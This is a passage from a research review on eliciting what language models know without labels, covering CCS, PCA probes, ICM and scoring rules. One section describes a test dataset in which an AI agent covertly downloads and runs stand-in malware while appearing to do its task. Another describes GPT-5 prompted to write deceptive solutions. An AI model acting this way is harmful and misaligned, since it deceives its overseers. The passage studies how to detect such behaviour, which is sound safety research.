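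The professor is still a planted distraction, like Alice. A better answer to the objection comes from LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still gave answers that matched the political labels better.

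A model with 8 billion parameters may contain little information about the accuracy of political claims, which would leave little for any method to elicit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the PCA ensembles favored factual correctness. The activations that the other probes used therefore contained at least some of this information.

Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the sexual explicitness labels. PCA ensembles, which had avoided the political distraction in LIAR, failed here, so a method's success on one dataset did not show that it was safe to use on the other.

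Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, that these prompts explicitly named the wanted property. Clear instructions were therefore not enough to make the methods target that property. The problem is worse if the wanted property is unrelated to anything the model would treat as relevant. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one containing the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and their label-free method could not find the hidden preference.

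### Can normalization remove the distraction?

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalization, which relies on the two texts in a contrast pair sharing the distracting word. They average the two activation vectors in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should largely cancel out of the average, as should the difference between "positive" and "negative". Whatever the two texts share remains, including "Banana" or "Shed". A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages. Neither the number of groups nor what distinguishes them has to be specified in advance.

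The final step is to normalize the positive and negative texts separately within each group. In the example above, every "positive" text in the Banana group has an activation of 1 and every "negative" text has 0. Subtracting each set's average turns all these activations into 0, which removes the distraction. The truth signal remains as long as each group contains a reasonable mix of positive and negative reviews. If all the Banana reviews were positive, the same subtraction would also remove the truth signal from that group.

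On Mistral-7B, cluster normalization helped a lot against random words. Against Alice's stated opinion, it helped CCS a lot but barely helped PCA.

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
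| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method generally helped on the five other models that Laurito and colleagues tried, though it lowered accuracy on one of them, Phi-2, in the stated-opinion test. It barely changed the gap between the plain prompt and the Professor Smith prompt. The researchers did not expect it to, since those prompts contain no distraction that divides the questions into groups. They also say the method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model is simulating.

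When Canavan and colleagues applied cluster normalization to the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. One possible reason is that the pairs did not form clean groups, because the professor gave a different number for each problem, whereas Laurito and colleagues used the same two random words throughout a dataset. Canavan and colleagues did not run the method on their other datasets, so its effect on natural distractions such as political leaning is unknown.

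### Unbalanced questions

Even without a competing feature, truth can become less prominent if most of the questions have the same correct answer. If every answer is Yes, normalization removes truth entirely. Suppose some number in the activations is 1 higher when a text is true, and the correct answer is Yes for a share *s* of the questions. After normalization, the Yes text's value minus the No text's value is 2(1 − *s*) when the answer is Yes and −2*s* when it is No. The variance of this difference is 4*s*(1 − *s*).

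| Share of questions with the answer Yes | Difference when Yes is correct | Difference when No is correct | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 80% | +0.4 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
| 90% | +0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |

The falling variance makes truth less salient, so another feature can more easily become the most prominent one. Even if a probe finds the right direction, the common answers end up close to its boundary, where a little noise can put them on the wrong side. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, CCS performed considerably worse once the split reached 80/20 on film reviews and 90/10 on a logical-entailment dataset. Real data may well be more skewed than that, because someone looking for rare failures in an AI system's work expects most of it to be fine.

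Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions to the mathematics problems from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did as well as with a balanced set or better. The variance formula is symmetric, so training on only incorrect solutions should have been just as harmful as training on only correct ones. The researchers call the result surprising and offer no explanation. The account based on normalization is therefore incomplete, and a user can't count on the favorable case, because a reasonably good system would produce mostly correct work.

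Canavan and colleagues' more realistic test of imbalance used sequences of ten computer commands. In the safe sequences, an AI agent was honestly trying to complete a task. In the malicious ones, it downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to do the task. The researchers trained each method on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, then used AUROC to measure how well it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

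A flaw in the dataset could inflate scores. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A detector could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.79 just by recognizing the weaker model's commands.

Even so, when the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. That probe learns from labeled comparisons of numbers, so the balance of the command data can't affect it. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. CCS could reach 0.75 on that smaller model with balanced data. The label-free methods performed poorly even on balanced commands. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as answer length.

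They suggest that a user could first get rough labels from zero-shot prompting and then use them to select a more balanced training set. But those labels could track a more salient feature than malice, in which case the new set would be balanced for the wrong property.

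## Can a language model label its own data by making the labels coherent?

CCS and similar probes look for truth in a model's activations. In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses only the model's output probabilities. Given unlabeled examples, such as claims to mark True or False, ICM searches for the labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The researchers then put the labeled examples in a prompt, or fine-tune the model on them, so that it can judge new examples.

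### The score

ICM gives a set of labeled examples *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = α · Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labeled examples) − *I*(*D*)

where *yᵢ* is the label of example *xᵢ*. The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. *I*(*D*) is the number of contradictions among the labels, and α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to them. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

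Mutual predictability alone allows every example to get the same label, since the model can easily learn the rule "everything is True" from the examples. ICM also counts contradictions, which is meant to prevent this. Under its rules, two different answers to a math problem can't both be true, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true either.

The effect of removing the consistency rule depends on the task. Without it, ICM rarely gave every example the same label on TruthfulQA but almost always did on Alpaca, a dataset where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

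### An example with four claims

Suppose a model has to label two answers to each of two sums. The table compares four possible labelings, using invented probabilities.

| | Correct | Reversed | Mixed | All True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 = 12 | True | False | True | True |
| 5 + 7 = 13 | False | True | False | True |
| 8 + 6 = 14 | True | False | False | True |
| 8 + 6 = 15 | False | True | True | True |
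| Probability of each label given the other three | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the logarithms | −0.42 | −2.04 | −4.82 | −0.21 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *U*(*D*) with α = 50 | −21 | −102 | −241 | −12 |

The mixed labeling is right about the first sum and wrong about the second, so no simple rule predicts its labels. The reversed labeling follows a rule that a model could partly learn from the examples. It still scores lower than the correct labeling because "True" and "False" already have meanings in the text the model learned from. This gives ICM an advantage over CCS, whose loss is the same for a probe and its opposite.

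The all-True labeling gets the best score despite its two contradictions. With α = 50, two contradictions lower the score only as much as a drop of 0.04 in the sum of the logarithms would. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so they added a separate step that repairs them.

Marking all four claims False would be harder to rule out. This labeling contains no contradictions, because the rule for mathematics doesn't require any of the answers to be true. Whether it scores higher than the correct labeling depends on the model. If the model gives "True" a high probability for 5 + 7 = 12 even when the other three claims are labeled False, the all-False labeling scores badly.

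### The search

ICM can't try every labeling of a large dataset, so it uses an approximate search based on simulated annealing, a standard optimization technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on and fewer later.

1. Pick eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. The search favors unlabeled examples related to labeled ones, such as another answer to the same question.
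3. Give the example the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the changes if they raise *U*(*D*). If they lower it by an amount *d*, keep them with probability exp(−*d*/*T*). Then return to step 2.

*T*, the temperature, starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. At the first step, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5, but by the thousandth step the chance is only about 2%. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search leave a poor labeling that no single change would improve.

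The number of initial labels is a compromise. When Wen and colleagues started with a random label on every example, the search often got stuck. With no initial labels, the model lacked the context to understand the task and did little better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, since the search can return to an example and correct its label.

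### The original results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for GSM8K, where the model judges whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and the 70-billion-parameter version for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. They compared fine-tuning on ICM's labels with fine-tuning on the benchmark's labels or on labels from GPT-4o, and also ran CCS.

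| Task | ICM | Benchmark labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on the first two tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. The Alpaca comparison is less demanding than the others because its human training labels are fairly noisy. One annotator labeled each training pair, while each test label is the majority vote of four.

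The researchers wrote that these results at first seemed too good to be true. They reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and one researcher replicated the findings with separate code on a different model.

The paper also tests ICM on a task at which models far exceed people: given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, pick the one more likely to be by the man. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as golden labels, while prompting with the human labels did much worse. This is the best evidence that ICM can elicit an ability that human labels would not. The task is unusual, though, because the bloggers had reported their own gender, so an answer key existed even though the annotators did poorly.

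In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of outputs, then used those labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all parts but one, and has it relabel the part left out. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on high-quality human labels.

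The two resulting assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These scores came from another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, so they don't directly measure how accurate the assistants' answers were.

ICM did less well when the reward models were tested directly. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM's labels reached 79% accuracy. It beat a counterpart trained on 512 human labels by 6% but did worse than one trained on 5,000. In an earlier experiment, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an ICM-trained assistant based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. The stronger model therefore gained more from human labels in these experiments, although the researchers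 expect label-free training to win when models greatly exceed people at the task.

ICM did no better than chance at labeling poems by a hidden preference for those that mention the sun, a task Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. Many labelings of the poems are coherent, and nothing indicates which one the experimenters had in mind.

### Do simpler methods work as well?

In 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produce its results. They measured how much each method closes the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples in its prompt and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. For example, if those accuracies are 50% and 70%, a method that reaches 65% recovers 75% of the gap.

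The simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels them at random, half True and half False. In bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model first answers some questions without examples. Eight of those answers then serve as examples while it answers new questions, and up to 128 of the new answers serve as examples in the final prompt. The researchers also tried making the answers logically consistent after each round. For each mathematics problem, they marked the highest-scoring solution True, along with any others that gave the same numerical answer, and marked the rest False.

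| Method | Share of the gap recovered by prompting | Share recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within 1 percentage point of prompting with golden labels. Since the label was random, the example could only have shown the model what the task was and how to answer, not which responses people prefer. Labels did matter on GSM8K, where accuracy peaked at about 61% with random labels and about 68% with golden ones.

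Part of the original gap also came from a formatting mistake. The prompts in Wen and colleagues' code ended with a space, which made the Llama models predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labeled examples. So much of what ICM recovered on these benchmarks was the ability to understand the question and answer in the right format. Recovering that ability is useful, but it's much easier than finding out what a model knows about questions that people can't answer.

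None of these simpler methods computes mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues consider it the most important part of ICM, but a mentor of the follow-up work commented on their forum post that the new results had made them more skeptical of this. The experiments don't settle the question because bootstrapping chooses each label in light of earlier ones, which Shrivastava and colleagues note may raise mutual predictability indirectly. The experiments do show that ICM's slow search is unnecessary on these datasets. ICM rescores all the labels whenever it considers a new one, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with the larger Llama took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

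Separate evidence suggests that coherent examples are useful. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels, and prompts with ICM's labels still worked substantially better. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran a similar test on opinion surveys in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, and ICM's labels led by about 8 percentage points. This is probably because a model can infer a rule from coherent examples but not from examples with scattered errors. If so, it could infer a wrong rule equally well from examples that coherently follow one.

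### Leaks, failed runs and larger datasets

The TruthfulQA result is less reliable than the others because the consistency rule reveals information about the correct labels. The dataset contains several answers to each question, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule forced two answers to have the same label if their true labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't. Working out whether the true labels match requires the answer key.

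One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same true label in the dataset, so the rule requires the model to label all four True or all four False. A model that recognizes London as a capital can mark that answer False, and the rule then requires it to mark Saint Petersburg False too, even if it knows nothing about Saint Petersburg. Deleting the labels from the data file would not fix this if the answers stayed grouped this way.

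Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. They ran the official code on 256 examples from Alpaca, using settings that the original team confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, which is worse than guessing. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Shrivastava and colleagues chose not to report the best accuracy from each run, because someone without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

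Other groups have had more success with ICM, so the failed runs don't show that it never works. One of these groups, Mahbub's team, is not fully independent of the original work, since Shi Feng co-wrote both papers. A separate team at the University of Zurich and the research institute IPM got good results on moral judgments.

The amount of data matters too. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labeled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. With about 30,000 examples, models fine-tuned on golden labels became about 10 percentage points more accurate. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this scale, but the label-free methods they tested mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55%. They suggest that training on so many correct labels teaches the model something new, whereas elicitation can only bring out what is already there. If so, matching golden labels on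 2,000 examples is a fairly easy test.

### When the correct label is an opinion

Benchmark labels for moral questions record what people think, whereas a solution to a mathematics problem is correct regardless of opinion. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgments on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time on every model. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models.

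Another test used ETHICS, a benchmark divided by type of moral reasoning. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday moral judgments, but only from 49% to 60% on questions labeled utilitarian. One of these questions is which game of hide and seek was more pleasant, one that made a younger brother giggle or one that tired him out enough to nap without whining. It's not obvious that this has a right answer, and a low score could mean that the model reasons poorly about consequences or just that it ranks pleasures differently from the annotators.

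"Accuracy" here means agreement with particular people. Norm Bank is meant to describe its participants' views, not to set a standard to follow. The annotators who wrote the short ETHICS scenarios were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes items on which too few of them agreed. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce common judgments in cases where people mostly agree. Doing this without labels is a real result, but it gives no evidence about disputed cases or about whether the common judgment is right.

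Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "women should have the right to equal pay", and counted how often each method failed to affirm the right. The error rate was 11.97% for the pretrained models, 9.85% for their chat versions and 4.1% for ICM. But a method that labeled every statement True would make no errors on this test, and mutual predictability rewards giving everything the same label. ICM's lower error rate may partly reflect this, so it's weak evidence that ICM elicited better moral judgment.

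Mahbub and colleagues define the correct label as the most common answer in a given country or political party, so the same question can have different correct labels for Brazil and Japan. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 71.7% accurate on a survey of 13 countries when prompted with ICM's labels and 71.2% accurate with the real survey answers. For US political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. ICM worked less well on smaller models. On three of four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 performed worse with ICM's examples than with no examples.

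ICM did especially badly for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, Mahbub and colleagues supplied and fixed the correct labels for four questions on which the model was least certain, then ran ICM again. Accuracy rose for all three countries, including by more than 30 percentage points to 70% for Nigeria, but the labels became less coherent. Choosing between the two sets of labels by their coherence score would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate set.

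### Why would coherence lead to the truth?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. They define coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. The most coherent set can differ from the set made by picking the most likely answer to each question. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more common on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more common on fries, also at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise for both. ICM's score is closely related to joint probability, but it is based on predicting each label from all the others rather than only from those before it.

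On this theory, the method's supervision comes from the model's training text, so it isn't really unsupervised. If that text mostly describes the world correctly, true answers will tend to be jointly more probable than false ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when a method combines some correct labels with a preference for coherent answers, a model closer to the true source of the data gives a better guarantee on worst-case accuracy. They caution that this guarantee is a lower bound, which may be far below the method's actual accuracy, and that they have not compared coherence with other ways of choosing among answers.

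A conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories contradict the training text and so start with a low joint probability. This reply works well for falsehoods that conflict with most of what a model has read, but not for errors that the text repeats consistently. Shrivastava and colleagues note that in real applications, some consistent and prominent human beliefs may be wrong. The theory behind coherence-based labeling also doesn't ensure that the labels are about the intended question. When Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual correctness of political statements, bootstrapped prompting gave labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness.

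One experiment suggests that coherence can expose errors that a direct judgment misses. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to sets of about five related mathematics problems, and other solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. They measured the probability that a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned to each solution. The deceptive solutions were more probable when taken separately, but the honest ones gained more probability when the model was given the related solutions together. This gain distinguished the two groups even though the mathematics was probably far beyond the small model. However, GPT-5 was prompted to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues say it's unclear whether the signal would detect naturally occurring deception or a model trained to deceive.

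The results support using coherence to apply a concept that the prompt names and the model already understands, such as whether a sum is right. They give much less reason to trust it where the model's training text is consistently mistaken or sparse, as it may be for Nigerian opinion. Even on grade-school mathematics, more optimization can reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues ran 40 rounds of coherence optimization on sets of 100 GSM8K problems, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. They recommend stopping when accuracy starts to decline, which requires some way of measuring accuracy.

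## What does an objective that rewards confidence do when the model does not know?

ICM has to label every claim True or False, and CCS gives a probe a worse loss for returning 0.5 than for consistently choosing true or false. Neither method has a good way to show that the model doesn't know. Some scores reward honest uncertainty, but computing them requires the correct answers.

### Why a confidence score ignores the model's belief

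Suppose a model has a belief of 0.7 that the answer to a question is Yes, and it reports some probability *q*. A simple confidence objective gives it the reward

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

An honest report of 0.7 earns 0.58, while a report of 1 earns the maximum of 1. The model's belief doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with a belief of 0.51 would also do best by reporting certainty. A report of 0 also earns 1, although it expresses certainty in the answer the model thinks less likely. A report of 0.5, the honest one for a model that has no idea, earns the least.

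In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that compares the report with the outcome. The Brier score is the loss (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer turns out to be Yes and 0 if it turns out to be No. A model with belief *b* expects a loss of

*b*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *b*)*q*² = (*q* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

Only (*q* − *b*)² depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *b*, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss.

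| Report *q* | Confidence reward (higher is better) | Expected Brier loss with belief 0.7 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Training on such a score can also correct a mistaken belief. If a model reports a 0.7 probability of Yes on 100 questions and the answer is Yes for only 40, its average Brier loss is 0.33. Reporting 0.4 would give a loss of 0.24, so training would push the reports toward 0.4. The confidence reward would push them from 0.7 toward 1.

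Another proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, a loss of −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Language models train on this score when they learn to predict text, with the next token as the outcome. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite a proof that this kind of training leads to calibration. But this calibration is about which text comes next and doesn't prevent false statements. A model that has never read someone's birthday may spread its probability sensibly over all the dates, but a date sampled from that distribution will usually be wrong. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

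Someone who doesn't know the outcome might substitute the model's own report. Replacing *b* with *q* in the expected Brier loss gives *q*(1 − *q*), which is zero at both 0 and 1. The confidence reward equals 1 minus twice this quantity, so it is a rescaled Brier score with the model's report in place of the truth. The same replacement turns the expected logarithmic loss into entropy, the usual measure of confidence.

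A more elaborate formula that depended only on the report would have the same problem, because the same report would maximize it whatever the model believed. Some scoring rules use other agents' reports instead of the outcome, but those agents may share the model's errors.

### Choosing a prompt by mutual information

The same problem arises when someone has to choose a prompt without labels, because the prompt that makes the model most confident may just make it favor one answer. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, proposed an early solution based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Here it measures how much the model's answer depends on the question:

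mutual information = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers

The first quantity is the entropy of the model's probabilities after they are averaged over all the questions. It is high when the prompt doesn't push the model toward one answer. The second is the entropy for each question, averaged over the questions. It is low when the model is confident.

The table compares three invented prompts on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the correct answer is Yes for half. Entropies are in nats, which means they are calculated with natural logarithms.

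| Model's answers under the prompt | Average entropy | Entropy of the average answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes at 99% to every question | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| The correct answer at 90% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Yes at 90% to the longer half of the questions, No at 90% to the shorter half | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |

Optimizing for confidence alone selects the first prompt, which has the lowest average entropy. Mutual information rules out that prompt because it produces the same answer to every question, but it can't distinguish the second prompt from the third, which sorts the questions by length. A prompt that led the model to answer every question wrongly with 90% confidence would also score 0.368.

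Mutual information can also be higher for a worse prompt when the correct answers are unbalanced. If the answer to 95% of the questions is Yes, a prompt under which the model is always certain and right scores 0.199. A prompt under which it sorts the same questions by length with 90% confidence would score 0.368.

Sorensen and colleagues expected the method to work because they thought GPT-3 was well calibrated. Earlier research had found that networks tend to be calibrated after about one pass through their training data, and the team estimated that GPT-3 had made 1.57 passes on average. If confidence matches accuracy, a prompt that makes the model more confident should also make it more accurate.

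The researchers wrote 20 prompt templates for each of eight datasets, covering tasks such as reading comprehension and film-review sentiment. They estimated each template's mutual information from 500 examples and ran the test on eight models with 124 million to 175 billion parameters. On the largest GPT-3, choosing the template with the highest mutual information closed, on average, 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's. The chosen template beat the average on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three.

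The method was less reliable on smaller models and on two datasets, COPA and WiC. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the best template reached only 54% accuracy, so no selection method could have helped much. On both datasets, leaving out the template with the highest mutual information would have led to a much worse choice. Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the answers from the top five templates to protect against such outliers.

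Sorensen and colleagues also compared choosing a template by mutual information, which requires no labels, with choosing the one that was most accurate on a few labeled examples. With very few examples, mutual information led to better templates on average. With more examples, choosing by accuracy often worked better. A handful of labels may therefore be too few for choosing a prompt by accuracy, but they could still be enough to show that the chosen prompt is badly wrong.

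The experiments were a fairly mild test of the method because people wrote all the templates and checked that the model responded in roughly the expected way. A sensible question about a film review is unlikely to make a model sort reviews by length. An automatic search through thousands of prompts would have more chances to find one that scores well for the wrong reason. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not guarantee high accuracy. They recommend the method only when users have some idea how much mutual information indicates sufficient accuracy on the task. Working that out would probably require labels from a similar task.

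### Questions without a correct answer

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting is a newer way to build a prompt without labels, using examples that the model labeled itself. Canavan and colleagues tested it and their other methods on questions with no objectively correct answer. They mixed solutions to GSM8K math problems with political claims, such as that the law should recognize the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They used another model to rewrite the claims so that none could be objectively correct or incorrect.

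They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for this test. Ideally, a method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims scores in between. The researchers used AUROC to score the mathematics alone. To measure whether the political claims received less extreme scores, they defined relative confidence as

½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*G − *μ*P)²]

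where *G* is the set of scores for the mathematics, *P* is the set of scores for the political claims, and *μ*G and *μ*P are their averages. The denominator is the variance of all the scores when both groups count equally. Relative confidence is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the mathematics scores.

Suppose half of the mathematics solutions score +2 and the other half −2. The table shows relative confidence for four possible sets of political scores.

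| Scores for the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 80% |
| Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| All +4 | 33% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every method that used no labels for the task itself had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two groups have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores are spread 82% as widely as the mathematics scores. A user who treated extreme scores as reliable would trust many judgments on political claims about as much as judgments on arithmetic.

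The methods failed in different ways. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but was overconfident about the political claims. CCS mostly separated the examples by the dataset they came from, which resembles the bottom row of the table. An ensemble of PCA probes, weighted by their accuracy on an easy labeled task, was worse at ranking the mathematics solutions. Low relative confidence therefore doesn't always mean a method gave individual political claims extreme scores in both directions.

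These results are unsurprising given how the methods are designed. The CCS loss discourages readings of 0.5, and bootstrapped prompting uses only examples labeled True or False, so the prompt contains no examples of withholding judgment.

A probe trained with labels, using 0.5 as the target for the political claims, did well, so the activations contained enough information to distinguish the two groups. But the probe could succeed just by recognizing political text, without detecting any uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing such different kinds of examples is unrealistic.

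The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the extreme scores. Every prompt ended with "I think this claim is", which can invite an opinion as well as a factual judgment. A high score for a political claim might then reflect agreement rather than certainty about a fact. That would be a more reasonable response, but a user who saw only the score could not tell which it reflected.

### Grading that rewards guessing

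Grading against an answer key can still reward confident guessing if it gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models continue to state falsehoods confidently. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

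*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even this guess would raise the expected score on a test that doesn't penalize errors. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

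Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 points by answering and should decline, while one that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points. This grading rewards a model for acting on its uncertainty, though it doesn't ask the model to report an exact probability as the Brier score does.

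The 2026 paper tested how grading affects the apparent value of a simple precaution, in which the model answers a question twice and declines if its answers are inconsistent. The test used 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. The shares of wrong answers below are differences between two rounded scores in the paper, so they may be off by a point.

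| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but still lowered accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If each wrong answer loses a point, the check improves the score of all four models.

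The check is a small agreement objective, so it requires no labels, but it can't catch an error that the model makes both times. With the check, about 13% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave were wrong, compared with about 28% without it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were about 37% with the check and 45% without it. Agreement between two answers was therefore useful evidence, but how useful depended heavily on the model.

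When the researchers also stated the stakes in the prompt, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so performance with explicit stakes may not carry over to everyday use.

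### How often do current models guess?

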